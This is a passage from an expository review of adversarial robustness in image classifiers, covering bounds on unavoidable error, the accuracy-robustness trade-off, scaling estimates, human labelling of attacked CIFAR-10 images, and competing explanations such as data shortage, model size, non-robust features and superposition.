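In the example, moving two of the cats counts as 0 each and moving the other two counts as 1 each, so C is 0.5 and the error is again 25%. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives related bounds from the geometry of the classes.

With more than two classes, the bound also depends on whether three or more perturbation sets share a point. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three equally likely images from three classes. If every two perturbation sets overlap but no image lies in all three, a classifier can pick at random between the two possible labels and be right half the time. If one image lies in all three sets, no classifier can be right more than a third of the time. The general bound is therefore the optimal value of a linear program with one constraint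 for every group of images whose perturbation sets share a point.

### Distances between real images

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images of different classes come to each other in four collections, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the ImageNet classes). The distance between two images is the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

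| Collection | Usual ε | Distance at which images conflict (2ε) | Closest pair, training images | Closest pair, test and training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The SVHN training figure leaves out three images, including one that appears twice with different labels. Restricted ImageNet also has a few duplicates and very noisy images.

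In CIFAR-10, even the closest training images of different classes are 54/255 apart, over three times the distance at which changes of up to 8/255 to each could make them identical. The lowest possible error on these images at 8/255 is therefore zero. Bhagoji and colleagues compared two of the ten classes, using 2,000 training images from each, and found no unavoidable errors until ε reached about 0.2, or 51/255. Dai and colleagues covered all ten classes but limited the Euclidean length of the change. Their bound on unavoidable error is still zero at a length of 2.0, which includes every change within the 8/255 limit.

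Yang and colleagues also proved that if the classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that picks the class nearest to the input resists every change of size up to r without losing any clean accuracy. For example, a cat image changed by at most r is still within r of the original, and it is at least r from every dog image because those were at least 2r from the original.

This classifier requires the distance to every possible cat and dog, but a real one has only training images. A new photograph of a cat may be closer to some training dog than to any training cat. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) warns that a robust classifier may not be learnable even if a perfectly robust one exists and an accurate one is easy to learn.

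Classes can also overlap in ways that a sample from them doesn't show. Bhagoji and colleagues solved the case of two normal distributions exactly. Suppose an input has 3,072 features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.054 in one class and −0.054 in the other. With no attack, the best classifier misclassifies 0.1% of inputs. If the attacker can change every feature by 0.027, the lowest possible error is 6.7%. With changes of 0.054, it is 50%, the same as guessing.

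But two random inputs from different classes typically differ by about 5 in at least one feature, and they conflict at ε = 0.054 only if they differ by less than 0.108 in every feature. A sample of realistic size would contain no conflicts, so the bound computed from it would be zero. The zero for CIFAR-10 is therefore weak evidence about photographs outside the dataset.

### When accuracy and robustness exclude each other

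Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which very high clean accuracy rules out high robust accuracy. It has the same features as the model of Tramèr and Boneh: one strong feature, which is right with probability p, and many faint ones with means of ±η. Together the faint features identify the class almost perfectly, but an attacker who can change each one by 2η can reverse them all. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of at most δ then has a robust accuracy of at most

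$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With p = 0.95 and 99% clean accuracy, the limit is 19 × 1% = 19%. If the classes are again cats and dogs and the classifier makes equally many errors on both, the argument goes as follows:

1. Take inputs whose strong feature points to "cat" while the faint ones point to "dog". Without an attack, 5% of dogs look like this.
2. A classifier that mislabels only 1% of dogs can answer "cat" on at most a fifth of these inputs.
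3. Under attack, 95% of cats look like this too, because the attacker has reversed their faint features.
4. The classifier therefore labels at most a fifth of these cats correctly, which is 19% of all cats. The other 5% look like typical dogs, and answering "cat" on those would use up the permitted errors much faster.

At 96% clean accuracy, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack, so in this problem robustness conflicts only with the last few points of clean accuracy.

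Yang and colleagues reply that the classes in this problem overlap, because normal distributions have no outer limit and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. They conclude that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification, since real images are well separated. But a sample from Tsipras and colleagues' problem would pass the same separation test, for the reason given above, and the trade-off would still hold.

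Other differences between the theorem's data and real images matter more. The theorem depends on thousands of features with independent noise, so a classifier can average out the noise and an attacker can shift all the features at once. In photographs, neighbouring pixels vary together. The theorem also requires an attack strong enough to reverse every faint feature, and nobody has shown that an attack of size 8/255 does this to all the useful faint cues in a photograph. Finally, the theorem applies to every classifier, including people, yet people can still recognise most attacked images.

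None of this rules out a milder trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people do worse than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because machines also use brittle cues that people ignore. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model has 99.5% clean accuracy. If the last few points of that accuracy depend on such cues, no defence can preserve them under attack.

### Results from high-dimensional geometry

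Another group of theorems shows that if a classifier makes some errors, most inputs lie close to one that it misclassifies. The main tool is the isoperimetric inequality, which in the plane means that a circle has the shortest boundary of all shapes with the same area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) explains the version for normal distributions. Among all sets with the same probability, the set of all points on one side of a flat boundary grows least when extended by a fixed distance.

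Suppose inputs follow a normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them. If the errors lie behind a flat boundary, half of all inputs are within a distance of 2.33 from an error, because Φ(−2.33) is 1%. No other arrangement of the errors makes this distance larger. A typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of about 4% of that length is enough to reach an error from half of all inputs.

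*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves similar results for inputs on a sphere and in a cube. The cube is the better model of images, since every colour value has a minimum and a maximum. The theorem requires that no class is concentrated in too small a part of the cube. When the attacker is limited in how much each colour value can change, the theorem guarantees adversarial examples in high dimensions only if that limit is the full range of values. It therefore puts no upper limit on robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255.

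These results also leave open the possibility that models could become more robust by making fewer errors. For data on two concentric spheres, *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) attributes the vulnerability to a small remaining error rate. It notes that if the same held for other data, defence would still be possible but would require better generalisation. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses the same kind of argument, but only for networks with random weights.

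Researchers have also measured how far the argument applies to real images. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) uses the term intrinsic robustness for the highest robust accuracy possible for a classifier with an error rate of at least α. It is

$$1 - h(\alpha, \varepsilon)$$

where h is the smallest share of inputs that can lie within ε of a set with probability α. If photographs filled their space like a normal distribution, h would be large. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated it for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 and found that, in most settings, the resulting limit was far above the robustness of the best models. Geometry alone therefore doesn't explain the shortfall.

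### Extrapolating from trained networks

Bartoldson and colleagues approached the ceiling from below, by measuring how robustness improves with scale. In 238 training runs, they varied the size of the network, the number of synthetic training images and the quality of those images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 if they match. Their main formula for the loss under attack, with their fitted constants, is

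$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. A second fit converts the loss to accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about one point higher than accuracy under AutoAttack:

$$\text{accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L$$

Their best network has 366 million weights and trained on 500 million samples with an FID of roughly 1.65. The three terms are then 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, which gives a predicted accuracy of about 74%, close to the network's actual score. A larger network and more images can reduce only the first two terms, but most of the loss comes from the third, which depends on image quality.

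With existing generators, the floor of 0.56 corresponds to about 84% accuracy. With perfect synthetic images, it drops to 0.48, or about 90%. The widely cited plateau near 90% therefore depends on a generator that nobody has. Accuracy also approaches these limits slowly. At 10^25 operations, about ten thousand times as many as the best network used, the formula predicts 80% with an existing generator and 86% with a perfect one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human level would take about 10^30 operations even with unlimited perfect data, which would keep 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024 running for around 3,000 years.

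The plateau comes partly from the choice of formula, which assumes a minimum loss that no amount of training can remove. A more complex formula that also fits the poorest generators puts the final loss at 0.52, or 87% accuracy. A simple power law with no minimum loss predicts about 88% accuracy after 10^25 operations with an existing generator, eight points more than the main formula does. The runs used at most about 100 million images, and all the networks were WideResNets trained with one method. A better network design or training method could have a different minimum loss.

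### People and the same attacked images

To find out whether the plateau reflects a limit of the task, the same team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. GPT-4 and three team members assigned each attacked image to one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the original images.

On average, the people labelled about 1,675 of the attacked images correctly. Adding the 7,371 images that the network got right gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. GPT-4 labelled 1,160 correctly, which gives 85.31%. The people's accuracy was about 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and at least 21% lower for every person.

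The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 were invalid adversarial images, which no longer showed the object named in their label. For 39% of these, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. For example, one image of a horse now looked like a dog. The rest showed no clear object.

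These counts divide the network's error in two ways.

| Part of the error | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| All errors under attack | 2,629 | 26.29% |
| Wrong even without an attack | 632 | 6.32% |
| Correct until attacked | 1,997 | 19.97% |
| Invalid after the attack | 727 | 7.27% |
| Still valid after the attack | 1,902 | 19.02% |

The published counts don't show how many of the 727 invalid images the network classified correctly before the attack. If it got all of them right, then 1,270 valid images were also correct until attacked. If it got fewer right, the number of valid images is higher, up to 1,902. So between 12.7 and 19.0 points of the 26.29% are failures of robustness, in which an attack changed the network's answer but left the picture readable. A network that got every valid image right and every invalid one wrong would score 92.73%.

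Removing the invalid images from the test raises the network's score to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%. The gap is 17 points with or without these images, so they explain why the ceiling is below 100% but not why the network scores so far below people.

The human figure of 90.46% is a rough estimate. It is calculated as if people would label all 7,371 remaining images correctly, which makes it too high. The attack was aimed at the network, and one aimed at people might fool them more often. But the same people misread more than a tenth of the original versions of these images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors.

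Three raters are also too few to show how much people differ, and all three worked on the project and knew the data set. The test for validity was lenient, since an image passed if one rater gave a confident correct answer, even if the others disagreed. A stricter rule would have classed more images as invalid. The close match between the human estimate of 90.46% and the predicted plateau is encouraging, but both numbers could easily be off by several points.

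Invalid images show that classes, as people see them, can be much closer together than the images in a dataset suggest. No CIFAR-10 image of a dog is within 54/255 of an image of a horse, yet an attacker found a picture that people take for a dog within 8/255 of a horse image. The bound of zero error doesn't account for this overlap because it counts only images that somebody photographed.

### Errors from keeping the same answer

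A model can be wrong on an invalid image because it keeps the answer it gave for the original image, even though the standard test counts that answer as correct. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples.

They made such examples from handwritten digits. For each digit, their program shifted and rotated training images of other classes to find the closest match, then altered the digit within the allowed limit to look more like that match. They also made some examples by hand. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of a group of people agreed on a new label.

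| Attack on 100 digits | Share that changed class for people |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Program, ε = 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, ε = 0.3 | 26% |
| Program, ε = 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, ε = 0.4 | 88% |

One digit classifier had a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4. When digits were altered within that limit, its labels matched people's on 60% of those altered by the program and 12% of those altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the classifier would keep the original label on pictures that now showed a different digit.

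The problem arises because pixel distance doesn't match what people see. A model trained to resist changes larger than the smallest one that alters an image's true class will make invariance errors. If it is trained to resist only smaller changes, it can still fail on larger ones that leave the class intact, such as a slight shift of the whole digit. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding a distance measure without this flaw is as hard as the classification task itself, because a classifier could use the measure to compare each input with labelled examples and always get the class right.

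The limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times as large as 8/255, so the percentages don't carry over to CIFAR-10. But the 727 invalid images show that 8/255 is enough to change the class of some photographs. There may be more such photographs among the 7,371 that the network got right, since AutoAttack searches only for changes that alter the model's answer. If so, an ideal classifier would change its answer when the class changed, the standard test would count that as an error, and the classifier's score could be below 92.73%.

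Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should leave out images that an attack can make invalid, and that researchers should look for attacks that keep the picture readable. They also found that the weaker attack used in training can produce invalid images, such as a picture of a horse altered so that people might take it for a dog. Adversarial training then teaches the network to label the picture a horse.

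### Small changes that affect people

Other experiments confirm that small perturbations can mislead people too. In a 2018 study summarised by Bartoldson and colleagues, Elsayed and colleagues briefly showed people images perturbed to fool ordinary networks. People were less accurate when they had to answer quickly, but generally not when they had enough time. Gaziv and colleagues reported in 2023 that images made by attacking robust networks mislead people more effectively. Changes of small Euclidean length to ImageNet photographs misled people, who may fail to find the correct class even with extra time. In 2022 Guo and colleagues found that neurons in the primate visual system are also vulnerable to adversarial perturbations.

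Stronger defences may therefore lead to attacks that work on people too. To fool a robust network, an attacker has to change the visible features of an object, and people rely on many of the same features. The estimate of 90.46% for human accuracy is for images that fool one particular network, so it is not a fixed standard. People might do worse on images that fool a better network.

### Robust models and human categories

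People and robust networks still disagree about many images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers trained to resist changes of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". They then asked 60 people to choose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

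Each of the four classifiers agreed with people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures made so that it and another classifier would disagree. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because the two always disagree and a person can side with only one. But no classifier scored well above that average, whereas in a simulation where people's choices followed one of the models, that model reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

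A fairer comparison comes from 17 other robust models that played no part in making the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no sign that the more robust of these models agreed with people more often.

The study suggests that a model could match the human score on attacked CIFAR-10 images and still place the boundaries between classes differently than people do. Because its pictures were not small alterations of photographs, it doesn't measure errors within a perturbation set or lower the estimated ceiling for robust accuracy. It also covers only eight classes and models trained for one kind of perturbation limit.

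## Why trained models stay below the ceiling

People label roughly 90% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly and the best networks about 75%, so a classifier much more robust than any trained so far probably exists. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists possible reasons why training does not find one. Finding it may take too much data or an infeasible amount of computation, or researchers may not have discovered the right algorithm yet. Other researchers blame the networks' size or the way they represent what they learn.

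### Too few examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that robust accuracy can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In the paper's data model, an input's d features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with standard deviation σ. Feature i has mean θᵢ in one class and −θᵢ in the other.

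Suppose there are 10,000 features, every θᵢ is 1 or −1, σ is 6, and an attacker may change each feature by 0.25.

1. A learner sees one example and uses its feature values as the weights of a linear classifier, reversing their signs if the example came from the second class.
2. On new inputs, the score in favour of the correct class averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 3,650. The classifier is therefore right 99.7% of the time.
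3. The weights consist mostly of noise, and their absolute values add up to about 48,500. The attacker can lower the score by 0.25 × 48,500 ≈ 12,100, which leaves an accuracy of about 28%.
4. A classifier that uses the true means as weights loses only 2,500 points of score to the attacker and almost never makes a mistake. A robust classifier therefore exists, but one example is not enough to find it.

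Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. As long as noise dominates the weights, the average score under attack stays positive only if

$$n > \frac{2}{\pi}\,\varepsilon^2\sigma^2$$

Schmidt and colleagues let the noise σ grow in proportion to d^(1/4), which is about the most at which one example still gives high ordinary accuracy. The number of examples required for robustness then grows as ε²√d. In the example above, five examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. With 100 million features and σ = 60, one example still gives 99.7% ordinary accuracy, but robustness requires more than 140 examples.

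Schmidt and colleagues proved that if the means come from a normal distribution, every algorithm trained on fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples has an expected error under attack close to one half. With so few examples, a learner's estimate of each mean can only be close to zero. An attacker who may change each feature by more than that estimate can move both classes to the same centre, which removes all the information the learner had for telling them apart.

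The result depends heavily on the type of data. In their second model, every feature is either 1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But rounding each feature back to 1 or −1 erases any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first needs no more examples than an ordinary one. Handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which may explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on them than on photographs.

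On CIFAR-10, Schmidt and colleagues' adversarially trained network fitted the training images completely even under attack. On test images, its accuracy was 87% without an attack and 47% under attack (its robust accuracy). A shortage of training data should produce this pattern, and adding training images does raise robust accuracy.

Other results limit how much a shortage of data can explain. Bubeck and colleagues proved that if each of a set of candidate tasks has a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. For the Gaussian model, that means about d examples at most. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that in the worst case over all data distributions, robust learning needs no more examples than ordinary learning, up to a constant factor. This doesn't contradict Schmidt and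 colleagues, because their distribution is unusually easy for ordinary learning. In the worst case, linear classifiers need a number of examples proportional to d, far more than √d.

These guarantees also assume a learner that makes the best use of its data, which adversarial training may not do. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (2026) suggests that adversarial training alone may not guarantee robust learning, and studies classifiers trained on random resamples of the data as an alternative. The gains from synthetic images also suggest that adversarial training fails to extract some of the information in its training set, because the information in those images was already there, apart from any useful assumptions built into the generator.

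Adversarial training works in some idealised cases. In the simplified transformer that Zhang and colleagues analysed, it succeeds against small perturbations if the number of examples times the squared signal-to-noise ratio is above a constant. Larger perturbations require more examples and also stop the attention mechanism from learning, so the transformer behaves like a linear model.

### Too few parameters

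Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that small models cannot fit noisy data smoothly. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Its Lipschitz constant L, the fastest rate at which its output can change, is then at least about

$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Fitting the data takes only about n parameters, but fitting it with a small, constant L takes about nd. For random labels of 1 and −1, the argument goes as follows:

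1. In many dimensions, the output of a smooth function is nearly always close to its average. A function with constant L therefore cannot output both 1 and −1 often. At least one of them has a probability of no more than about exp(−d/L²).
2. Both labels are common in the data, so the probability that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent about e^p noticeably different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. The probability that any of them fits is at most exp(p − nd/L²).
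4. This is negligible unless p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the formula above.

The bound is nearly the best possible, because a sum of smooth bumps, one centred on each training example, fits the data with n(d + 1) parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves an earlier conjecture of this kind, up to a logarithmic factor. It also constructs a smooth two-layer network with 2n neurons for well-separated data in high dimensions. These constructions show that smooth solutions exist, but not that training finds them.

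Bubeck and Sellke roughly compared the law with experiments on handwritten digits. If the 60,000 images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 10^6 to 10^7 parameters. In the experiments of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated that good robust models need 10^10 to 10^11 parameters, about a hundred times as many as robust networks had at the time. They call these estimates highly speculative.

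The explanation is harder to apply to CIFAR-10. Its 50,000 training images have 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million even if every dimension counts. The best plain network on the leaderboard has 366 million weights, so a shortage of parameters for fitting the original images cannot explain its errors. The requirement would be far higher if the hundreds of millions of synthetic images it was trained on counted as separate examples, but the law applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels, so stopping training before that point avoids the requirement.

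The number nd also depends on a strong assumption about how tightly smooth functions of the data concentrate around their average. Under a weaker assumption, Bubeck and Sellke's argument requires only about n√d parameters for a constant L, or 2.8 million for CIFAR-10. Peter (2026) proved in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* that the original bound still holds under weaker concentration as long as the number of parameters, multiplied by a logarithmic factor, is at most about 61n. Far above that level, the bound weakens for some distributions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) assumes only that the data are bounded and gives a bound that grows as n^(1/d), which is 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

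Even where the law holds, having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites work showing that networks that train only their last layer, on top of fixed random units, stay vulnerable at every size. The law also concerns smoothness and training error, while robust accuracy is measured on new images. Bubeck and Sellke called the link between the two an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to connect them, but its general bound on smoothness again grows only as n^(1/d).

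The Lipschitz constant is also an awkward measure for classifiers, because multiplying all scores by 100 makes the constant 100 times larger without changing any answer. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) instead used the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the label changes. They proved that a classifier with about as many parameters as examples must have a small average distance if it fits noisy data. In their experiments on digits and CIFAR-10, the distance grew as networks became wider. This supports the view that size is one requirement for robustness, but many images can still lie close to a mistake even when the average distance is large.

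### Too much computation

A robust classifier can exist and still be practically impossible to learn. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, built such a task from a generator whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key:

1. Inputs in class A are a 0 followed by a string from the generator. Inputs in class B are a 1 followed by a truly random string.
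2. An ordinary classifier only has to read the first bit, so learning it is trivial.
3. An attacker sets the first bit to 0 on every input.
4. The classifier now has to tell generated strings from random ones. Someone with the key can do this, but if the generator is secure, no efficient algorithm can learn to do it from examples.

The earlier construction by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn needs no cryptographic assumption. It hides the robust difference between the classes in a few unknown directions of a high-dimensional space. They proved that algorithms that use only averages over the data, such as gradient descent, would need exponentially many queries to find this difference.

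Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, found that the robust classifier in the secret-key construction is practical only against a small, fixed number of changed bits, because it tries every combination of bits that the attacker might have changed. Using error-correcting codes, they built tasks for which an efficient classifier exists that tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits, but no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier that does better than chance. They also built tasks in which robust classification is possible only with unlimited computing time, even for someone who knows everything about the data.

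Classifying photographs is probably unlike these tasks. Degwekar and colleagues proved that any task with an efficient robust classifier that cannot be learned would provide a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. With some natural extra properties, it would also provide a form of public-key encryption. They would find it very surprising if classifying pictures of cats and dogs did this, and they suggest that an efficient learning method exists but has not yet been found.

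Their proof covers only a strong form of hardness, in which a single efficient attacker defeats every efficient learner. It doesn't rule out tasks on which gradient descent fails but another method works. "Efficient" also includes any computation that grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, so reaching human-level robustness with current methods could take the estimated 10^30 operations even without a cryptographic barrier.

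Progress in adversarial training is further evidence against a cryptographic barrier. In the constructed tasks, no efficient learner does better than guessing under attack, whereas robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from 44% to 75%. People can also recognise most attacked images, so an efficient robust classifier exists, although evolution may have given human vision advantages that a network trained from scratch lacks.

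Some simple robust classifiers are provably no harder to learn than ordinary ones. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives an algorithm that learns to separate classes with a flat boundary and matches the running time of the best non-robust method. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) shows that robust classes of functions can be learned efficiently even when no function in the class fits the data perfectly. It leaves open whether, for some of these classes, every efficient method must output a non-robust classifier.

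### Non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues argued in 2019 that networks are vulnerable because they learn real patterns that people do not notice. They called these patterns non-robust features, since they help to predict the label but a small perturbation can reverse them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated their main experiment on CIFAR-10:

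1. Take each training image and use PGD to alter it slightly until an ordinary network assigns it to another class. A picture of a dog might become a "cat".
2. Label the altered picture "cat", although people still see a dog.
3. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

With randomly chosen target classes, the new network classified 62.0% of the test images correctly. In a harder version, every class had a fixed target, such as "cat" for all birds. The visible shapes in the training images were then always paired with the wrong label, but the network still scored 33.4%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. The perturbations towards "cat" must therefore contain patterns that also occur in images of real cats.

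Nakkiran showed in the same year that not all adversarial examples work this way. He made examples that fooled one network but not others trained the same way, and networks trained on them learned almost nothing useful. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, accuracy fell to 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed ones. They call such examples adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one network.

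To count the bugs, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starts. They measured how much an attack changed the copies' average output, then divided this by the usual difference in that output between clean images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks for which this ratio was below 0.1. Sharpness-aware training makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights.

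| Limit on the change | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Almost every successful attack on an ordinary network at 8/255 also affects the copies, which fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. But more than a third of successful attacks on an adversarially trained network are close to pure bugs. Attacks lowered that network's accuracy by about 26 points, from 87.8% to 61.6%, so bugs account for roughly ten of those points. The cut-off of 0.1 is arbitrary, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between bugs and features.

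Sharpness-aware training removed many bugs but left the features as fragile as those in ordinary networks. Changing the features took an average perturbation of 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1 in both cases, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

Clean data do not force a network to use robust features either. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. In the replication, a network trained normally on these images had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 again worked on the copies, which suggests the network had found new fragile patterns in the rebuilt images.

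### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A layer with n neurons has room for only n directions at right angles to each other. Networks can represent more than n features by letting their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once.

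An attacker can activate many features at once. Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps slightly with 50 unrelated features, so that raising any one of them by 1 raises "cat" by 0.1. Raising all 50 by 0.2 then raises "cat" by 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1. The same can happen again in every later layer.

Gorton and Lewis tested this on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Both patterns had exceptions, and some arrangements of features were more robust than their amount of superposition would predict.

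Gorton and Lewis also studied ResNet-18 classifiers for ImageNet, using sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of standard networks, and images attacked with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images did. Both findings fit the theory, but neither shows that superposition causes the vulnerability, because they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network. A robust network ignores many faint patterns, so it may simply have fewer features to store.

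Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, varied the overlap between features by narrowing the layer before the output. In a small artificial task, the perturbations found by PGD closely matched those predicted from the overlaps, and all 1,000 attacks failed without compression. In vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10, overlaps between the ten classes predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes with a correlation of 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten. Attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions. Overlap in this layer is therefore enough to make a network vulnerable, but it explains little about attacks on a network with room for every class. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more.

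The accounts disagree about where the fragility comes from. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to patterns in the data that are themselves fragile. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same pattern can be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause, while Stevinson and colleagues say only that it is sufficient. Gorton and Lewis also suggest an untested reinterpretation of the experiment with wrong-looking labels, in which the perturbations activate combinations of useful features that interfere with each other.

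The test for bugs cannot show whether superposition causes an attack. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, attacks transferred 98% of the time between networks with similar overlaps and 5% of the time when the overlaps differed. Superposition can therefore produce both the attacks that Crawford and colleagues attribute to features and those they call bugs.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

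Attacking a model's training images would help to distinguish a shortage of data from the other causes. A network short of data should resist attacks on those images but fail on new ones, while a network that is too small or poorly optimised should fail on both. Networks trained on small data sets already show the first pattern. Running the same test on the record-holding models, which were trained on hundreds of millions of synthetic images, would show whether data are still the main limit.

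Researchers could test whether network size or computation limits robustness by training on a task with a known robust solution. A robust teacher network would label an unlimited supply of generated images, and a student of the same design would train on them from a random start. The student is large enough to match the teacher, so if it stays much less robust, the training method is the cause. That result would not prove that the task is computationally hard, since a different algorithm might succeed. Starting another student close to the teacher's weights would show whether training can keep a robust solution that it cannot find. Repeating the experiment with fewer images or smaller students would measure the effects of data and size separately.

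To compare non-robust features and superposition as causes of adversarial examples, researchers could vary each independently. They could generate one set of images in which faint patterns predict the label and another in which they don't. They could then train networks with different amounts of superposition on each set, keeping clean accuracy equal. If the faint patterns are the cause, removing them should make every network more robust. If superposition is the cause, reducing it should help even when the patterns remain. Reducing superposition throughout a large network is hard, and nobody has yet done it directly.
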